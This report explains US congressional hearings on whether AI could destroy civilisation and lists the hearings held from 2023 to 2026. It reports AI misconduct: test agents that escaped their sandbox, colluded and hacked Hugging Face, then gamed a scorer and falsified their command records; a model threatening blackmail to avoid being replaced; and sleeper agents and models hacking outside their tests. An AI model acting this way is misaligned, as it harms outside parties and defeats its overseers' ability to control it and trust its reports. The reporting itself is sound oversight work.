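# Congressional hearings on whether AI could undermine or destroy civilisation

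## What a congressional hearing is and what it can do

A congressional hearing is a formal session at which a committee of the United States Congress takes testimony for an official record. Both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, do most of their detailed work through committees of their own members. Since 2023, several of these committees have questioned scientists, company executives, former employees of AI developers and a few philosophers about how dangerous AI could become, including whether it could cripple or end human civilisation.

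A hearing gathers information and puts people on the record. It does not make law. The Congressional Research Service, in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), explains that no rule obliges a committee to draft a bill from the testimony it hears, or to take any bill further afterwards. (The Service is the nonpartisan staff that does research for members of Congress.)

### Committees and their subjects

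Every standing (permanent) committee has a jurisdiction, the set of subjects its chamber assigns to it in House Rule X or Senate Rule XXV. The dangers that people attribute to AI fall under several of these subjects. The commerce committees deal with companies that sell across state lines, so a safety standard for AI developers would probably go to them. The judiciary committees handle criminal law, civil liberties and the courts, including the question of who can sue when an AI system does harm. The homeland security committees look at attacks on infrastructure. The House science committee covers federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works on ways to measure and test AI systems. If an AI system broke into a power grid, all of these committees would have a reason to hold a hearing.

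The Senate usually refers a bill to a committee based on the bill's predominant subject, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*, though it can also send one bill to several committees, in sequence or at the same time. A committee can hold a hearing before anyone has introduced a bill, so several committees can hold hearings on AI risk in the same month without first settling which of them would handle the legislation.

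Jurisdiction matters most when a witness is unwilling to testify. A committee cannot compel testimony on matters outside its jurisdiction, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). The standard example is the Supreme Court case *United States v. Rumely* (1953). A committee authorised to investigate lobbying had demanded information from the secretary of an organisation that published and sold political books. The Court read "lobbying activities" narrowly, as covering only direct approaches to Congress, and concluded that the committee could not enforce a subpoena against a man who had sought only to influence public opinion. A committee that wants an AI company's internal safety tests would do well to tie its demand to a subject within its jurisdiction.

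### Legislative, oversight and investigative hearings

Legislative hearings collect information on a bill, or on a subject that may become one. For example, a legislative hearing could consider whether Congress should make developers test their most capable systems before release. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out existing laws and programmes, so a committee might ask whether a federal testing body has enough staff. Investigative hearings usually start from an allegation of wrongdoing by officials, or by private people and companies whose conduct may call for a new law. They tend to be more adversarial, and their witnesses more often appear under subpoena and under oath. The Senate also holds confirmation hearings on the president's nominees to office.

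Each chamber has one set of rules for all these types of hearing, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that the types overlap. A congressional inquiry into a past incident may begin with letters and document requests, move to an investigative hearing and end with a bill.

### A hearing from start to finish

The chair, who belongs to the majority party, has wide latitude over a hearing's subject and how it runs. Senate committees give notice of the time, place and purpose of a hearing (Heitshusen, 2026, *Senate Committee Hearings*, Congressional Research Service). At an investigative hearing, the chair's opening statement has legal weight because it helps to establish which questions are pertinent.

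Witnesses can testify only if invited. Staff identify candidates and often interview them first. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees generally try to represent a range of views but are free to invite only people who share the same view. If most of the minority party's members on a Senate committee ask, they can call witnesses of their own choice on at least one day of the hearings (the Appropriations Committee is exempt). They seldom invoke this rule formally because the two parties usually agree on a list.

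A House hearing on AI in September 2025 had three witnesses. The printed record, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), identifies one of them as the minority's witness. The balance of opinion on such a panel results from negotiation between the two parties, so it is poor evidence of how opinion divides among experts.

Witnesses file written testimony in advance. Senate rules require it at least one day before the hearing for nearly all committees, and individual committees usually ask for 24 to 72 hours, according to the companion guide on testimony, also entitled *Senate Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). House committees frequently ask for 24 to 48 hours (*House Committee Hearings*, Congressional Research Service, 2015). Committees seldom limit the length of written testimony, and it is the place to find a witness's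 full argument. Witnesses summarise it aloud at the hearing, and in September 2025 each had five minutes to do so.

Some committees then swear in the witnesses. Most Senate committees rarely do so at legislative hearings and do so more often at investigative and confirmation hearings. But all the witnesses at the September 2025 hearing took an oath, even though it was a general discussion of AI's future and no one was accused of wrongdoing.

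Lying to a congressional committee can be a crime whether or not the witness is under oath. A sworn witness who wilfully lies about a material matter commits perjury if a quorum is present, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. A separate law, which requires no oath, punishes wilfully false statements to a committee with up to five years in prison, and the Congressional Research Service reads it as broad enough to cover interviews with committee staff. Both offences require a wilful falsehood, so neither covers an honest forecast about AI that later proves wrong.

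Members then question the witnesses. They commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, although some committees go by order of arrival, and staff often draft the questions. *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Sachs and Vincent, 1999) describes the House's five-minute rule, which lets a member question each witness for five minutes until every member of the committee has had a turn. In practice a member may have five minutes for the whole panel, as happened in September 2025.

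That is very little time for this subject. At the same hearing Samuel Hammond, an economist at a technology policy group, called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" for when AI systems might begin to build their own successors, and leaned towards 2029. A few minutes later Representative John McGuire, who had asked for answers "as quickly as possible", told Hammond that his prediction was 2026 and went straight on to the next witness.

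After a hearing, members can send a witness written questions, called questions for the record. The committee can print the answers with the rest of the record, alongside letters from people who did not testify. Witnesses have time to define terms and cite evidence, so written answers suit a technical or philosophical point better than a five-minute exchange. But the answers can be harder to find than the testimony. The printed volume for September 2025 lists questions for the record to the minority's witness, with only a note that the documents "may be available upon request".

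Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of each open session online within 21 business days, unless they receive a waiver because of technical barriers. The testimony on a committee's website often omits the questions and answers, so anyone checking a quotation from that part of a hearing needs the webcast or transcript.

### What a subpoena adds

Most people accept an invitation to testify because it gives them a public platform. Committees use subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear or hand over documents, mainly for those who refuse. In an inquiry into an AI company, the documents may matter more than the testimony. A chief executive who testifies voluntarily can describe the company's safety tests in general terms, but the committee can subpoena the results.

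Who may issue one depends on the committee. In most House committees the chair can do it alone, often after consulting or notifying the ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority party. Senate chairs usually need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) shows how much this varies among the committees that deal with AI:

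- On Senate Judiciary, the chair needs the ranking member's agreement or a vote of the committee.
- On Senate Commerce, the chair can go ahead if the ranking member has not objected within 72 hours, weekends excluded. After an objection, the committee can still authorise the subpoena by vote.
- On Senate Homeland Security, the chair can act without the minority's consent but must give notice and normally wait 72 hours.

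These rules belong to the Congress that sits until early January 2027, and the committees of the next one will adopt their own.

A person who receives a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. Those who object usually refuse to comply, then raise their objections once Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. Congress has two main ways to enforce one. It can refer the refusal for prosecution as criminal contempt, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department claims the final say on whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the information. Congress can also sue for a court order to comply, and the Senate approved such a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company, in the 2023–2024 Congress. Each chamber can also arrest and detain a defiant witness, though neither appears to have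 done so since the 1930s. A witness under subpoena keeps the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

Some committees can also take depositions, which are private interviews under oath. For the current Congress, the House has given this power to the chairs of all its standing committees except Rules. Staff lawyers can ask the questions without any member in the room, which allows long technical questioning that would be impossible in five-minute turns.

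### Briefings, roundtables, panels and markups

Public hearings are a small part of how Congress gathers information. Even in formal investigations, most of the work consists of staff conversations, voluntary briefings and document requests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Committees also organise seminars and roundtables, and individual members hold events. Press reports and websites often call all of these "hearings". For example, *Congressional Testimony Transcripts*, from the transcription company Rev, gives the title "ICE Whistleblower Hearing" to an event that its summary describes as a public forum held by congressional Democrats.

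| Event | Who may attend | Oath | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Committee members and invited witnesses; the public too, unless the committee votes to close it | At the committee's discretion or under its rules | Written testimony and a transcript or recording, often with answers to later questions |
| Private briefing | Members or staff, and the people they invite | Normally none | Usually nothing public |
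| Roundtable | Participants whom the organisers invite; sometimes the public | Normally none | Whatever the organisers publish |
| A member's own panel | Anyone the member invites | None with the force of a committee oath | Whatever the member publishes |
| Markup | Committee members, who debate and vote; the public can usually watch | None, since members are not taking testimony | Amendments and votes, and a written report if the committee sends the bill on |

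A markup is a session where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. It usually follows a hearing on the same subject, and at this stage members have to commit to specific wording.

A panel organised by a single member can still produce valuable evidence, but the organiser chooses every speaker and the other party has no right to add one. The simplest way to check whether a reported hearing was official is to look for an official notice. The U.S. Senate's *Hearings & Meetings* page lists the date, place, committee and topic of coming sessions, and committees keep pages for past ones. For example, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's entry for *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) includes the room, the chair's statement and the written testimony of three witnesses.

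### The British comparison

In the British House of Commons, select committees do much of this work. These are cross-party groups of members, and most of them shadow a government department. A select committee announces an inquiry, invites written evidence from the public, questions witnesses and then normally publishes a report with conclusions and recommendations. By convention, the government replies in writing within about two months. An American committee need not publish anything beyond the hearing transcript, and the executive branch has no general duty to answer what witnesses said. But the American committee has more power over legislation because it can mark up a bill itself, which means debating and amending it. In the Commons, a separate committee usually does this.

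### Terms that AI witnesses use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Automated AI research means using AI systems to design and train their successors. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down important AI systems.

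Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but witnesses sometimes use the term more narrowly. In September 2025 Hammond told the House subcommittee that leading companies aim to build superintelligent AI able to outperform humans "in every domain". In the same statement he said it was plausible that the first "superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians" would arrive by the end of that year, though he expected such systems to still struggle with things that people find trivial. A member who asks when superintelligence will arrive therefore needs to ask first whether the witness means the broad or the narrow sense.

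## Hearings on what advanced AI might do

Since May 2023, members of Congress have repeatedly asked experts about future dangers from AI. Some of the best-known events where they did so were not hearings.

| Date | Organiser | Type of event | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Hearing | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
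| 25 July 2023 | The same subcommittee | Hearing | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 6 December 2023 | A group of senators | Closed forum, not a hearing | Russell, Bengio, Andrew Ng and others |
| 17 September 2024 | The same Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing | Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Hearing | Altman and executives of AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft |
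| 25 June 2025 | House select committee on China | Hearing | Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments) |
| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee | Hearing | Samuel Hammond, Nicol Turner Lee, Kinsey Fabrizio |
| 16 April 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee | Roundtable, not a hearing | Beall, Robert Atkinson, Spencer Overton and others |
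| 29 April 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | Livestreamed panel, not a hearing | Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan |
| 16 September 2026 | Sanders | Private briefing, not a hearing | Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra |

Two other hearings covered related subjects. A hearing in November 2023 was about the philosophy of AI, and the "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026 was about what AI agents had already done.

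### The Senate hearings of 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the May 2023 hearing with a recorded imitation of his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the words. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then listed harms that were already visible, such as disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and housing discrimination. "Perhaps the biggest nightmare", he said, was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and thought nobody in the room knew.

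Blumenthal came close to asking about extinction. He reminded Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of current AI methods, told the senators he doubted that employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that his industry would do significant harm to the world, which he thought could happen in many ways.

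John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might, deliberately or by accident, use it to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. Because his question assumed the danger, he did not learn whether the witnesses believed in it.

In what became the hearing's best-known proposal, Altman called for a new agency to license the most capable models, with safety standards and independent audits. The standards would include a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, highlighted his support for licensing in its response the next day and also drew the comparison with social media (CNAS, 2023). The technology news site GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including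 his own.

Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, asked instead for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. In her prepared remarks she disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals, PBS reported. Several senators sided with Altman, and the law firm Pillsbury names the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters of a federal AI agency. Their reasons had little to do with extinction. A same-day memorandum from another law firm, Akin Gump (2023), listed the committee's worries as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

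Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard from two leading computer scientists and the head of a second AI company. This time Blumenthal raised extinction himself, saying the witnesses' written testimony described dangers that potentially included "even human extinction". He called their views objective and based on fact. He also wanted the proposed agency to fund research on countermeasures against AI that had escaped control. He said the hearing's purpose was to "write real laws, enforceable laws". Thirteen senators had attended in May, but the record of the July hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists only five. Many senators were still flying back to Washington that day, so attendance may not be a good measure of their interest.

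Russell, a Berkeley professor, made the most general case. He said the field's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. His written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), describes his research as an attempt to work out how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than they are. The problem he has studied most is that a machine may pursue an objective that its designers specified badly. He gave the example of social media algorithms, which developers trained to maximise clicks and which learned to do so by manipulating users. He said the problem is worse with language models because nobody knows what their objectives are.

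Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), a transcript of the session, records what he asked for:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people
- a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself
- the recall of any system that breaks the rules

Developers might object that language models cannot reliably obey such rules. Russell said that was no excuse.

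Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind current AI, told the senators he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He changed his mind because systems like ChatGPT had improved by a leap that surprised him and many colleagues. He asked for licences, independent audits, and safety research on the same scale as the world's spending on making AI more capable. Because no regulation would work perfectly, he also wanted secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defences against rogue AI.

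Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, divided the risks by how soon they might arrive. He put autonomous models that threatened humanity in the long-term category and covered them only in his written testimony. He used his brief spoken testimony to discuss biological weapons. Anthropic and outside specialists had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the expert knowledge an attacker would otherwise lack. They found that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. This forecast was easier to check than anything said that day about superintelligence, because it named a capability and a date. Amodei wanted tight control of the chip supply, mandatory safety tests before any new model's release, and money for research on how to test.

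When the questions began, Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley first asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, and argued that control of AI by a handful of companies was itself the danger. But the session returned to larger risks, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, commended the "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (Center for AI Policy, 2023).

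### A closed forum and a panel of former insiders

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a series of AI forums with three colleagues from both parties. The 6 December forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". No committee convened it, and the press and public could not attend. The remaining record is prepared text, such as the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which draws partly on his July testimony.

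The guests disagreed. Bengio and Russell took part, as did Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who thinks fears of extinction are overblown. A public exchange between them would have been valuable, because July's panel had included no one who rejected those fears. But outsiders can only compare their statements and cannot see how either side answered the other.

In September 2024 Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies, including Mitchell, formerly of Google, and Harris, formerly of Meta. Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and left soon after he returned. She told the senators that many people inside the leading companies take AGI seriously as a goal and believe that, at worst, it could lead to human extinction. Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, thought AGI could arrive in as little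 as three years. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

Former employees can tell a committee things that a chief executive may prefer to leave out, such as Saunders's account of weak security. A committee could check that account against company records. Toner's account of what her former colleagues believe is evidence that the fear is sincere and common among people who build these systems, but not that it is correct. Among other things, the witnesses asked for independent audits and legal protection for whistleblowers, which would help Congress find out more whether or not the fear is justified.

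### Altman's change of position

In May 2025, with Republicans in control of the Senate, the Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval, like the one he attributed to Europe. Altman said it would be disastrous and that he favoured a single, light-touch federal framework.

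Two years earlier, Altman had proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models, which is a form of prior approval. His position had clearly changed, but Cruz's question was leading. Cruz did not ask whether Altman still wanted licences for a narrow group of very powerful systems, or what had changed his assessment of the danger. A member who questions him again could show him the 2023 proposal and ask which part he now thinks is mistaken.

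### Two races

The House select committee on China met on 25 June 2025 to discuss how the United States could stay ahead in AI. The committee can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the House floor. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, its senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He said no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe, and that he was drafting a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values.

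Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was the familiar contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was towards superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time". Any country could lose the second race, including the one that built superintelligence first, because people might lose control of it.

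Beall softened his case when he spoke at the hearing. In the written testimony that the U.S. House of Representatives posted online, he says it is "not hyperbole" that superintelligence could bring an existential crisis. He also compares the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, says that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggests that a treaty with China may be necessary. In the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he says it "might not be hyperbole" to expect a crisis, and he asks only for a narrow dialogue if uncontrollable systems seem imminent.

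Neither version gives much evidence for these claims. Beall pointed to warnings from Nobel laureates and to reports that the people building these systems were buying bunkers. These are reasons to take the question seriously, but they do not explain how a superintelligent system would escape control. His two races are also harder to separate than he suggested, because the same companies and chips are in both. He wanted "deregulation and acceleration" in the first, but no member asked him how the country could do that without also speeding up the second.

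His most specific request was for a classified federal programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of AI being used as a weapon. The programme would give Congress information before members had to decide anything, so it could appeal even to those who doubted the rest of his argument.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also tied safety to competition, saying that winning the race was necessary but not enough. He thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. That date is now very close, and a committee could ask him how current systems compare with his description.

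Clark also told members about an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that an executive would soon replace the model and that he was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the researchers had built an extreme situation to draw out the behaviour, and that nobody had yet seen it in real use.

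Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish the results. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months and then change. Clark replied that researchers can build such a "sleeper agent", that it is very hard to detect, and that testing one model for it would take an Anthropic team about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," said Dunn. His unease was reasonable, because Clark had explained why the public would hear about dangerous behaviour but not why the behaviour would do no harm. The blogger thezvi made the same criticism in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, though he agreed with Clark that Dunn had no cause to worry yet.

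Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. Moran then asked what red line China must not cross, and Beall put it at the point where a system could build its successors by itself. This red line is unusually practical because a company can measure how much of its research AI already does. It applies just as much to American companies as to China.

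Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about loss of control more directly than anyone else that day. She asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone, and whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had used most of her five minutes on budgets and infrastructure, so she asked for the answers in writing.

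Not everyone shared this concern. Mahnken, a defence strategist, listed overregulation among the worst mistakes Congress could make. He feared that the country would move too slowly because it was "worrying about all the things that could happen". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark disagreed, and compared safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help to sell cars. That comparison fits faults that customers can notice better than it fits a danger that falls mainly on people who never bought the product.

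Clark was more cautious when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses. He said it was too early because the tests did not yet exist, but he hoped to have standard ones within a year. In July 2023 his chief executive had told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Clark, like Altman, had therefore become warier of compulsory rules.

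The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, called this hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. He may be right, but earlier discussions had set a low standard, and members spent most of this one on chips, electricity, jobs and Chinese espionage.

At the September 2025 House Oversight hearing, subcommittee chair Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, asked Hammond what worried him most about AI that could build its own successors. He said it was losing control, either of the systems themselves or of how widely powerful capabilities spread. Mace took this to mean a system "that can hack every system, every grid everywhere" at once. Hammond agreed that attacks on infrastructure would come, and the conversation moved on to hacking, a danger Congress already knows how to discuss. His original worry about losing control got no further attention.

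Turner Lee, of the Brookings Institution, told the same hearing that she was "far more skeptical" of AGI and of existential threats in the foreseeable future, because too little is known. She still wanted audits and human oversight of automated decisions. She based her case on harms already under way, such as biased lending and voice-cloning scams aimed at older people, according to the record of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

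### Questions about destruction in 2026

At another House Oversight subcommittee event, a roundtable on 16 April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the roundtable.

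Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also wanted serious federal funding for AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Beall, who returned to Congress ten months after his testimony on the two races, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security. Overton, a law professor, said that voters look to their representatives for protection, not to companies.

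Members of both parties sounded more anxious than senators had in 2023. Many mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted to selected customers because of the model's apparent skill at hacking. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put safeguards in place before "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if politicians did not prepare for AI's effects. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more cheerful and compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*.

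Members of both parties have taken up the subject. In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley ran their hearings as partners, and in June 2025 two Democrats and two Republicans asked the sharpest questions about control of AI. In 2023 members kept comparing AI to social media, which Congress had failed to regulate in time. By 2025 most of them talked about China, and witnesses who wanted to slow AI down had to explain why this would not give China the lead.

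Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, tried to answer that objection by inviting Chinese experts to his 75-minute panel on 29 April. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who advise on AI safety and governance in China, joined Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. All four agreed that prominent warnings about extinction were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Tegmark suggested that anyone who doubted the danger visit the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was the one in the cages.

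The Chinese guests made points that had been missing from hearings on the race with China. Xue called the race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and said that both have an interest in safety research. He also thought that existing international efforts were fragmented, partly because the risks are so uncertain. Zeng argued that current systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much these systems understand. Even members who doubt that superintelligence is coming would have to answer this concern, since it is about current systems.

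Sanders exaggerated when he told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion" of extinction in the Senate. A Senate subcommittee had heard from Russell and Bengio on this subject almost three years earlier, and senators had held a forum on doomsday, although no binding law had followed. His own panel was good evidence that some Chinese and Western researchers share a fear of extinction, but it did not show how common that fear is, because none of the speakers he chose rejected the extinction framing.

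Bernie Sanders called a private briefing for 16 September, open to senators of both parties, with an hour set aside for three speakers. The speakers included Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, and Cotra, who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. At the May 2023 hearing, the head of OpenAI had drawn the most attention. Cotra could tell senators about systems that had already acted outside their limits, so they no longer had to rely on forecasts alone.

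### Committees outside the United States

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered the same dangers in its February 2024 report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It worried that exaggerated fears would distract ministers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

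In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It based its case on severe risks to human rights, so it did not have to settle whether extinction was likely before recommending a law.

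## Inquiries into what AI agents have already done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Until then, members of Congress had mostly asked about dangers AI might pose in the future, and witnesses had answered with forecasts. Now members could open an incident inquiry, a legislative inquiry into something that has already happened, and ask for dates, decisions and records.

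Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask when the agents had begun trying to get around the company's security, when they had reached the internet, and whether OpenAI had noticed the breach before or after Hugging Face did (Representative Casar's office, 2026). These questions have factual answers, most of which should be in OpenAI's logs. By contrast, nobody could check Altman's answer when Blumenthal asked him in May 2023 to describe his biggest nightmare.

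### What happened, and what outsiders could examine

According to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reports that the models also got into accounts on four other online services, where OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage.

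OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. It first reported that the agents had been trying to steal the test answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An outside review followed on 26 August, by researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can act on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring system worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had at some point made it look as though they had run different commands from the ones they actually ran, though METR called this falsification small-scale.

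The second explanation is more worrying because an agent that studies the scorer and alters its own records goes beyond stealing test answers and tries to stop people from finding out that it cheated.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and wrote a 91-page report. METR accepted no payment. OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily and, as Platformer pointed out, had no legal duty to make so much detail public. The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They also did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation or establish when the company first knew what the agents were doing. According to Hawley, they could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. The report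 therefore documents the agents' actions that week well but contains little about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

### Requests for hearings and answers

Congress reacted quickly, though mostly by letter. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, cited the break-in to argue for a strong federal testing system. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect and stop the activity as it happened.

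On 10 August, the day of Casar's letter to OpenAI, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, for open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and independent experts would testify (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They also cited three incidents that Anthropic had failed to detect for months, in which its models had left a test environment and hacked another organisation. As members of the minority party, the signatories could not schedule a hearing themselves. Johnson and President Trump met AI executives on 29 September, but in private.

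OpenAI answered Representative Casar's questions on 31 August, a week after his deadline. Casar's office (2026) published his follow-up letter, in which he called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. He also said that the response revealed significant security errors, including a badly isolated test environment.

The most detailed demand came from Hawley, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent Altman a six-page letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it contained 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and requests for a wide range of documents. MeriTalk's account allows a rough grouping:

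| What Hawley sought | His requests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | A description of the test environment, how the agents reached the internet, every model involved, and details of a second wave of attacks on OpenAI's internal systems |
| Timing | A complete timeline with timestamps, covering the unusual behaviour, its containment, the repairs and the steps to prevent a repeat |
| Decisions | Why OpenAI continued its evaluations after earlier signs of unauthorised activity, and why the outside reviewers had limited access to some records and models |
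| Documents | Internal policies, training materials, source code, logs, communications, incident records and the agreements that governed the outside review |

He also asked who should be responsible for similar incidents and how to protect critical infrastructure and personal data. OpenAI has no special authority on those questions, which are for Congress to decide.

Hawley had already called OpenAI's decision to continue the evaluations reckless, writing that the company "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior". METR could not confirm this because its review had not established when OpenAI found out. But The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* found support for the charge in OpenAI's own account of 26 August, which said an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board. It is still unclear who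 at the company understood what this meant and whether they could have stopped the test. Internal messages are more likely than a prepared statement to settle that.

A full answer to Hawley would still not explain why the agents behaved as they did. METR had proposed in July that investigators of serious incidents look for the root cause, including whether something in a model's training had produced the behaviour. Outside experts would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data to do this. Hawley's staff could learn from documents whether OpenAI had been careless, but they would need far more technical help to find the cause of the agents' behaviour, and only knowing the cause would help anyone predict what the next model will do.

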